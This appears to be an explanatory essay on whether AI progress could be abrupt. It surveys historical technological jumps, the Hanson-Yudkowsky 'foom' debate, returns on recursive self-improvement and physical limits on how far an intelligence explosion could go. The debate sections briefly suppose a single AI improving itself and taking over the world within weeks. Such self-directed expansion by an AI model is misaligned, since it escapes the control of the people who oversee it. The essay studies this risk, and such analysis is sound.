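The law also has odd implications for the recent past. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil equates the twentieth century with about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate. If the rate doubled every decade, as he assumes, the decade from 1900 to 1910 brought about a week of progress at the 2000 rate, even though the Wright brothers flew, Einstein published special relativity and Ford began selling the Model T in those years.

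Population and output figures for the distant past are poor, but they don't depend on judgments about what was important enough to count. They support Kurzweil's claim that change has accelerated over the very long run, but not that it was still accelerating in recent decades.

### Jumps in single technologies

Individual technologies provide many more cases. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Its researchers then studied 38 trends. They were looking for jumps, and they warn that their sample is heavily skewed towards trends that contain them.

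They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century and five that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too noisy or sparse for the departure to be remarkable. The ten large ones were:

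| Event | Measure | Years of progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
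| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### The first nuclear weapons

The largest jump in the table is in explosives, and it is also one of the easiest to check. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would have the same effect as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, from about the year 800, rates roughly 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, from 1942, was the best chemical explosive before the atomic bomb and rates about 1.8. Explosives had improved 3.6-fold in 1,142 years, or one doubling about every 618 years.

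"Fat Man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, weighed a little over four and a half tonnes and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Grace puts its power per tonne at around 4,500 times that of TNT, or 2,500 times that of hexanitrobenzene. A 2,500-fold gain is 11.3 doublings, which would have taken about 7,000 years at 618 years per doubling.

The exact number means little, because a straight line through the same two chemical explosives would make the jump equal to about four million years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found that the jump exceeded 3,000 years of progress on every trend the researchers tried.

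However, there was no clear jump in explosive power per dollar in 1945. In 2014 dollars, each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The nuclear figure rises to $111,000 if it includes developing the bomb and building the factories. The comparison is rough, because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

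*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) explains the jump mainly by physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and almost nothing lies between. Engineers could still have started with weak nuclear bombs and improved them gradually, except that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass. A reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the power of only about ten tons of TNT. But that weapon was so light that its power per kilogram was still far beyond that of any chemical explosive.

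### What the jumps had in common

Some of the jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners were on trend to reach only about six years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes became faster every year without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. By 1919, when they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record rose suddenly even though aeroplanes had improved gradually over sixteen years.

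The intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern. An unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do so was bound to break the record for crossing speed by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

Jumps were also much more common on measures that were not the main point of the technology. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each when the less robust ones are included, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air but was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

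Several famous inventions caused no robust jump on the measures AI Impacts examined. US deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly before doctors used penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are too poor to be sure.

Finally, a jump often marked the start of faster progress. The rate of improvement changed sharply in fifteen of the 38 trends, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

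### What base rate does this give?

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. But it went looking for jumps, so this is at best an upper limit on how common they are among technologies in general.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for jumps by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gave four in fifty, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.

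That guess looks reasonable. AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies, including seven that he considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If three-sevenths of his 12 big jumps passed the same test, the total would be about five in fifty. But his list has its own bias, because Wikipedia's editors include technologies that turned out to be important. He also relied mostly on his own judgement instead of measuring each trend.

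Sempere also estimated that a technology of the kind that jumps has about a 1% chance of jumping in any given year. Since only about one technology in ten is of that kind, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade. AI Impacts' trends also had, on average, about a 0.1% chance of a jump each year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of AI Impacts' trends go back thousands of years, while Sempere counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology.

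For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance that it is the kind of technology that jumps and, if it is, a 2% chance of a jump each year. Together, these give about a 5% chance of a jump within a decade. He admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment.

Each of these figures is for a single technology or measure, and AI has many. If twenty independent measures each had a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade, the chance of at least one jumping would be about 18%. That jump might matter little, as with the *Great Eastern*.

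There are reasons to think AI should progress more smoothly than the average technology. Thousands of researchers work directly on its overall performance, and in AI Impacts' sample of 38 trends, the six that came closest to measuring how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. Two of the 38 trends were about AI, in chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

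The base rate may not apply to AI, mainly because humans did the research behind every technology in both samples. The argument for an intelligence explosion is that AI will take over that research, and a record of human inventors can't show how likely a jump would be after that. Specific knowledge can also quickly outweigh a base rate. In early 1938, a forecaster using Sempere's figures would have given explosives about a 1% chance of a large jump within ten years. By the end of 1939, many physicists thought an atomic bomb was plausible, and the forecaster should have raised the estimate substantially. For any one measure of AI, 1% a decade is a reasonable starting estimate, but good evidence that AI was close to a threshold, or about to take over its own development, would justify a much higher one.

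## Why might a small gain in intelligence produce a large gain in power?

The record of past inventions leaves out an earlier change that mattered more than any of them, the evolution of humans. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, and their brains are still much alike. Yet there are now more than eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do with their forests. Several writers on AI take this as evidence that a small improvement to a mind can enormously increase what it can do.

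### The argument from human evolution

The argument has six steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share the same basic plan, and the human brain is about three times as large.
2. Natural selection works through small changes and had only a few million years to make them, so it cannot have added much that was entirely new.
3. Humans nevertheless have science, industry and cities, and chimpanzees have nothing comparable.
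4. A modest change to a mind can therefore produce a change in power out of all proportion to it.
5. Human intelligence is not a ceiling, so further modest changes could have similar effects.
6. Engineers, or AI systems themselves, could make such changes far faster than natural selection did.

Few people dispute the facts in the first three steps. The disagreement is about what follows from them.

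The argument's best-known advocate is Yudkowsky, who debated it with Hanson in late 2008 on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that people are so similar to chimpanzees in brain design, and so much more powerful, that "the upward slope must be really steep". He estimated that four chimpanzees have as much brain as one person, but wrote that they are not equivalent to one.

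*Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen intelligence. The Believer predicts that early humans will one day design complex machines in centuries, while natural selection needs millions of years. The Skeptic answers that chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic's argument sounds sensible but is completely wrong, though the Believer can only guess why. Perhaps what a slightly better brain learns in childhood builds on itself, or perhaps a mind with one part missing hardly works at all.

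When a reader asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it wasn't, and said that if the analogy proved anything, the debate would be over. The dialogue does show that a careful forecaster could have missed a change of this size. That is a reason to be modest about predicting the next one, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect it.

The claim that more gains lie beyond the human level needs separate support, and Yudkowsky offered two arguments for it. The first was that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, one would have appeared earlier, among less intelligent creatures, so people are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed. The second was that the human mind has obvious flaws. He said scientists spend most of their time on false leads, silly ideas and bathroom breaks, and estimated that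 fixing this would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that people can spot a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

The first of these arguments is the better one. It suggests that intelligence could go well beyond the human level, although it doesn't show that small gains in intelligence would still produce large gains in power there.

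### What the 2008 debate was about

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to outdo people eventually, and Hanson expected the world economy to double every week to every month once they did. They disagreed about whether a single project could get there alone, an event they called "foom". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture. In 2008 Hanson understood Yudkowsky to predict that such an AI could go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky said his core argument would hold even if it took two years.

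Yudkowsky's case depends on a distinction between what makes improvements and what gets improved. The cats that natural selection produced did not improve the process that made them. People have improved their tools and science, but their brains have hardly changed since the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite itself would be the first improver fully able to improve itself.

For Yudkowsky, the effect of a small gain in intelligence depends on whether it sets off further gains. If drug companies introduced a series of pills that each added five IQ points, he thought the economy might double every seven years or so instead of about every sixteen, which would be a big change but nothing like foom.

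### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky described several ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden gain. He covered three of them in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008).

In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. Yudkowsky guessed that human ancestors went through a similar cascade, which chimpanzees never began. In his account, apes that were good at modelling one another became better at modelling themselves, which helped language develop, which brought politics and an advantage for anyone who could outwit a rival. He compared this to falling up the stairs, because each step makes the next more likely.

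A cycle feeds its output back in as input. One example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942 from about 330 tonnes of graphite and 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, according to If Anyone Builds It's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. If k is 0.9994, a chain reaction dies out after about 1,700 splits on average, but if k is 1.0006, it can keep growing until something stops it.

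Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With layer 57 in place, his team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step, the radiation rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would not level off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. Adding layer 57 had a far larger effect than adding layer 56.

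The example shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but also that crossing one need not be abrupt. The pile grew slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down because a few of its neutrons emerged late. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The threshold determined only whether the reaction would keep growing, while its speed depended on how far k was above 1 and how long each round took. Yudkowsky also admitted that uranium atoms split in the same way every time, while an AI would have to invent a new improvement for every round.

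An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's main example is Newton's calculus. Natural selection rarely finds anything like it, and he explained why with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number. Later they evolve a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet. By then, general addition would bring them no advantage, so they never evolve it, even though a person could learn the general rule in an afternoon.

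Recursion, in which a system improves the process it uses to make improvements, is the most important of the four for foom. Yudkowsky's closest real example was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could rewrite any of them, including the rules for rewriting rules. EURISKO won a national war-game championship, but it soon stopped finding ways to improve itself.

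An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, has the same trouble when someone runs it on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to find another 4%, then another 0.8%. It never gets past 25%. Yudkowsky's answer was that these systems were below the threshold, because they lacked anything like human insight. That may be right, but it means that history contains plenty of cascades and insights and no example of the runaway recursion on which his conclusion depends. (He also listed a fifth source, "magic", for whatever a smarter mind might discover that people cannot foresee.)

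### Hanson's reply: many small innovations

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

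Hanson thought Engelbart's team would have done little better even if its members had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a wide community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because a mouse helps people use computers but does little to help them invent a better mouse.

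In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson explains that innovation looks smooth on the largest scales because it consists of many small, fairly independent lumps. For example, if 10,000 equally valuable innovations arrive at random in a typical year, the annual total will usually vary by only about 1%. If the same progress comes from four big innovations, it will vary by about 50%, and a team that finds two of them could get far ahead.

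The main question in the debate was therefore how lumpy progress in AI would be. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small parts and pieces of knowledge inside it. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, and projects share standards and buy from one another, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead of the others. Hanson had worked in AI research and had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts".

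Hanson also calculated how many doublings a lone project would need to match the world's capacity. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. But Hanson wanted to measure a system by its total capacity to get things done, and the world has the capacity of around ten billion people. A project that started with the capacity of one person would need about 33 doublings to match that, and he expected it to start much lower.

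Yudkowsky would say that this calculation assumes a mind's power can be counted in units of a smaller mind, which he denies. If four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, ten billion people might not add up to one superintelligence. This reply is fair, but it again depends entirely on the chimpanzee comparison.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He argued that if changes to whatever does the improving matter most, the arrival of human minds should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. In his growth-mode estimates, the three speed-ups are similar in size. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's theory but doesn't refute it, because the first speed-up compares two different quantities, the growth of brains and the growth of populations.

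Hanson's best point, made in a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, was that genes can hardly ever pass from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy the innovations in human brains. People, however, can copy one another, which has limited how far ahead any group has got by inventing something first. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved algorithms in their own heads, so the barrier between humans and AIs would be much like the one between species.

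Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different competitions. Hanson gives a good reason to think that one AI project would not easily get ahead of the others, because they can copy its methods. He gives much less reason to think that people could keep up with AI as a whole, and Yudkowsky called this the weak point of Hanson's case in their debate.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the question more carefully as how much an AI gets back when it invests its mental work in getting better at mental work, by acquiring more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He used the reactor's k as a metaphor for this return and described three possibilities.

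| Return on each improvement | Yudkowsky's name | Why someone might expect it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Most problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal gain | Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles every month to every year |
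| Far above 1 | Intelligence explosion | An AI can improve its own "brain", which people have never been able to do | One AI improves rapidly by rewriting itself or getting more hardware |

The fizzle is more extreme than it may look. Suppose the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work, so a million units of work bring a gain of 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to its million and tries again, its gain rises only to about 6.000003, and further rounds of reinvestment add similarly little.

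Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle is human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each stage should have taken far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Rough modern figures support this. *Australopithecus*, with a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, appeared some four million years ago. *Homo erectus*, with about 900, appeared two million years later, and *Homo sapiens*, with about 1,350, about 1.6 million years after that.

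Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, the Believer says that brains would not have kept growing if evolution had been running into diminishing returns. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so an ape with extra brain tissue that did nothing useful would have been at a disadvantage. The Skeptic suggests that large brains might merely have attracted mates, as a peacock's tail does. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also asked what a sudden thousandfold increase in hardware might do for an AI, if a fourfold difference in brain volume separates people from chimpanzees.

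Yudkowsky called his comparison of the two evolutionary steps "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a more careful version led to about the same conclusion. The comparison is decent evidence that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder for natural selection to produce on the way to the human brain. But it compares only the time each step took, and time is a good measure of difficulty only if selection for intelligence was equally strong throughout.

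### Christiano's reply: evolution was aiming at something else

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano, who denies that evolution was mainly selecting apes for their skill with technology. He accepts that if it had been, the human case would count heavily against his view that AI will improve without jumps, because it would mean that tripling a mind's computing power and adjusting it slightly could transform what it can do. But he argues that a chimpanzee's success in life depends very little on technology, science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years.

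If breeders had selected dogs for their coats for centuries and then began to select for speed, the dogs would get much faster within a few generations, because nobody had yet used the easy improvements. Greyhounds would probably improve more slowly, because breeders have selected them for speed all along. Christiano thinks AI is like the greyhound. Companies pay for every small gain in usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements early and one at a time.

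Yudkowsky answers that natural selection pushed at a roughly constant rate, and in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he says that it did not speed up during human evolution. But in the same essay he guesses that language and politics increased the pressure to outwit rivals. Both statements can be true if the total strength of selection stayed the same while more of it went into intelligence. However, Christiano's point is that selection shifted toward intelligence in this way. Such a shift also weakens the comparison of *Homo erectus* with *Homo sapiens*, because steady progress under growing pressure is what diminishing returns would look like.

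*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* largely agrees with Christiano about evolution, but points out that if evolution produced human intelligence while barely selecting for it, intelligence may be easier to build than people thought. It also rejects his argument that AI should advance gradually because evolution can only work gradually. A gradual route to general intelligence exists, but engineers may find a shorter one.

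Engineers can also leave easy gains unmade, as evolution did. They improve the abilities they know how to measure, so if their tests leave out a very important one, untapped gains in it could accumulate until someone notices. This is the most serious answer to Christiano, because it requires only an ordinary mistake. But in a competitive industry, such an oversight should last months or years, not millions of years.

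### The cultural account

Another explanation for human success is that people accumulate knowledge, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. An uneducated person alone in a forest is not obviously much more powerful than a chimpanzee. In *Out of Our Minds*, Woods and Hare, who study ape psychology, write that something happened to human brains that made people "master cooperators", able to build up knowledge quickly.

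The dates support this account. People have had brains of about the present size for roughly 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 10,000 years ago and industrialised about 250 years ago. For most of that time, they were fairly successful apes with good stone tools. The rise in human power since farming began owes almost nothing to bigger brains. The isolated Tasmanians who lost their bone tools also had the same brains as everyone else.

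*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with replies, includes two versions of this argument. Grace suggests that humans took over from other species because people share a great deal of information, while members of other species share almost none. Another critic compares the chimpanzee to a highly developed machine missing one part, the ability to handle symbols. The critic argues that adding this part made a huge difference, but that computers will not make the same leap because they have been good with symbols from the start. The reply in the collection is that pocket calculators are also good with symbols but have not taken over anything, and that computing is missing a different part, since engineers have huge amounts of hardware but lack the right algorithms for general intelligence.

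The obvious objection to the cultural account is that culture needs a suitable brain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not become able to take part in the human economy. Yudkowsky argues that the scientific method cannot by itself explain human success, because chimpanzees cannot be taught it. So a modest change in the brain did matter enormously, even if its effects took hundreds of thousands of years to appear. An AI need not wait that long, because it can read what people have already written.

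The cultural account preserves the claim that small changes can have large effects, but it alters what the claim predicts. It places the large gap between minds that can build on one another's work and minds that cannot, and humans have already crossed that gap. An AI that gained this ability might improve very suddenly, but the jump would only let it make the kind of progress that people already make. A jump from human level to far beyond would need a second threshold, and the comparison with chimpanzees provides no evidence of one.

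### The premise that matters most

The argument therefore depends on the premise that returns to intelligence stay steep above the human level, even when engineers have been trying to increase intelligence all along. Human evolution shows that returns were steep once, at a lower level of intelligence, under a process that selected mostly for other things. This makes the premise plausible enough to take seriously, but it is one case, and Christiano's account and the cultural account both explain it without the premise.

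Experiments on AI could provide better evidence than arguments about apes. Researchers could build two systems with the same design and training data, one four times as large as the other, and give both the same long research projects. They could then have four copies of the smaller system, or four hundred, work together on those projects. If enough copies could match the larger system, power would grow roughly as Hanson expects, by adding up many modest contributions. If no number of copies could match it, the larger system's advantage would be like a human's over a chimpanzee. The experiment would be most informative with systems that already do research better than people, since the premise applies to them.

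A second test is how much weakness in one ability reduces an AI system's overall performance. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of abilities that AI still needed in 2020: understanding language as people do, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing its own thinking. On Christiano's view, a system good at three of these and poor at the fourth would still be quite capable. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute would expect it to be far weaker than a system with all four. Engineers could check by slowly weakening one ability in a system that has all four and seeing whether its performance declines gradually or collapses.

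## Why do some expect gains of many orders of magnitude?

Several writers argue that minds are nowhere near the best that physics allows. Human brains and today's computers both fall short of the physical limits by many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so self-improvement that began to accelerate could go very far before reaching them. If minds were already close to those limits, progress would soon stop, even if small gains in intelligence brought large gains in power. This argument concerns only how far self-improvement could go, and whether it would accelerate depends on how quickly better AI produces still better AI.

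### Faster minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared digital minds with biological ones in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that also appears as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast. Slow signals also limit a brain's size. For any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain must fit into about a ninth of a cubic metre. An electronic system could do the same at the size of a dwarf planet.

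These are differences between components, and a mind made of faster components need not think faster by the same factor. Bostrom notes that the brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once, and that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. A language model typically needs millions of clock cycles to produce one word. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that an AI able to replace the researchers at an AI company would think 30 times as fast as those researchers, far less than ten million times.

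A thirtyfold speedup would still matter a great deal for long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, because adding people does not shorten them. A proof that takes a mathematician a year would take an AI that fast about twelve days.

### Cheap copies

Training a human expert takes decades, and the next expert has to start from nothing. An AI company needs to train a system only once and can then copy it. The company already owns enough computers to run many copies, because training the system takes much more computing power than running one copy.

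Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that trains a system with 10^28 arithmetic operations on computers that perform 10^21 a second, which takes nearly four months. If running the system takes as much computing as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second, the same computers can run a million copies at human speed, or about 30,000 at 30 times human speed. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of copies making a decade of progress in algorithms, worth more than five orders of magnitude, in a year or less.

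Copies would have other advantages over a large human workforce. Bostrom suggests that a billion copies could pool their memories every hour, so each would know what the others had learned. Unlike large groups of people, they could also all share a single goal.

But a million copies would not do a million times as much. Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and compete for the same computers to run experiments. Identical copies would also tend to miss the same things. Davidson and Houlden guess that doubling the number of AI researchers would speed up software progress by only about 23%. At that rate, a thousand times as many researchers would speed it up about eightfold.

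### Energy per operation

The best-established limit concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

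In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use this to estimate how energy-efficient chips could become. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. A perfect conventional chip could therefore perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by a factor of three million, or about six and a half orders of magnitude.

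The brain is only a little more energy-efficient than a chip. A person at rest uses about 60 to 80 watts, according to *But won't we run out of data* from If Anyone Builds It, and the brain uses about a fifth of that. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs six to eight times as many per joule as a chip, but still roughly 400,000 times fewer than Landauer's limit allows.

Nobody knows how to build a chip anywhere near this limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, a little over two of the six orders of magnitude. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, Moore's law has either stalled or will soon reach physical limits, depending on how one measures chips. The other four orders of magnitude would require a different kind of computer. Reversible computers,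 which avoid erasing information, could in principle even go beyond Landauer's limit, but they are more speculative.

### Learning from less

Software is the largest and shakiest part of the estimate. Davidson and colleagues begin with how much computing a person needs to learn. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 in total. They assume that a future AI system, which they call GPT-6, would need 10^29 operations to train. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, it would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human learning would be a gain of five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, which brings the total to 9 to 17, and they use the midpoint, 13.

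Davidson and Houlden list where the improvements on the brain might come from:

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a mind of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | at least 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the brain's design | 3 to 100 times |
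| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The top row rests on a comparison with language models. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections between neurons but takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. By a common rule of thumb, a language model should train on about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable connections, so a model the size of the brain would need two million times as much data as a person gets. Nobody knows whether brains follow the same rule, but if they do, a smaller model trained for longer could match the brain using about 30,000 times less computing. Evolution could not use this method because people do not live long enough.

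Multiplying the low figures in the table gives a gain of about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about fourteen. Davidson and Houlden thought fourteen was too high, partly because some of the gains might overlap, and reduced it to ten. They then added two to six orders of magnitude for the gap between AI and human learning, for a total of six to sixteen.

A single judgement about overlap therefore changed the upper end by a factor of ten thousand. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors said he had interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess the sizes. He called the results "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's range. Known historical gains are also far smaller. Davidson and Houlden know of none much larger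 than a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years, for models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2.

The figure for the brain is uncertain too. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) compared the human retina with computer-vision programs and concluded that matching a whole brain would take 10^13 operations a second. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec raised the estimate to 10^14. Sotala, who has catalogued the advantages of digital minds, cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^25 for running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. That probably overstates what thinking requires, because such a copy would also simulate a lot of biology. But if 10^18 were right, a lifetime of learning would take 10^27 operations, and the gap between people and the imagined GPT-6 would shrink from five orders of magnitude to two.

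Arithmetic gives a simpler reason to doubt that human thought is close to any limit. Moravec points out that people struggle to process about one digit a second, even with tens of billions of neurons. If someone could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second. That is a gain of about twelve orders of magnitude from better organisation alone, though only at arithmetic. Moravec thinks abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, whereas animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had little time to organise the brain for it. If he is right, AI has more room to improve on people in science and engineering than in seeing or walking.

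The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* disagrees, arguing that hardware is already reaching its limits and that algorithms probably will too. Its argument is good for hardware, at least for the present kind of chip, but weaker for algorithms, because people seem to learn with far less computation than AI systems do, though the exact ratio is unknown.

### Three explosions, one after another

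*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the mines, building sites and factories that produce more chips. The paper measures all three by effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Gains from the three loops multiply, so a tenfold gain from each would raise effective compute a thousandfold, or by three orders of magnitude.

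Energy is the main limit on adding more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips were using 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these allow a 300,000-fold gain, which they round down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the sun gives off would add about nine more.

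The three loops could produce three kinds of intelligence explosion:

| Explosion | What AI improves | Orders of magnitude added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and data | 13 | 13 |
| AI-technology | Chip designs as well | 6 | 19 |
| Full-stack, with energy from Earth | The number of chips as well | 5 | 24 |
| Full-stack, with all the sun's energy | The number of chips, in space | 9 | 33 |

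(The main text of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses 12 for software, which makes every total one lower. With a range of 9 to 17 for software alone, the difference hardly matters.)

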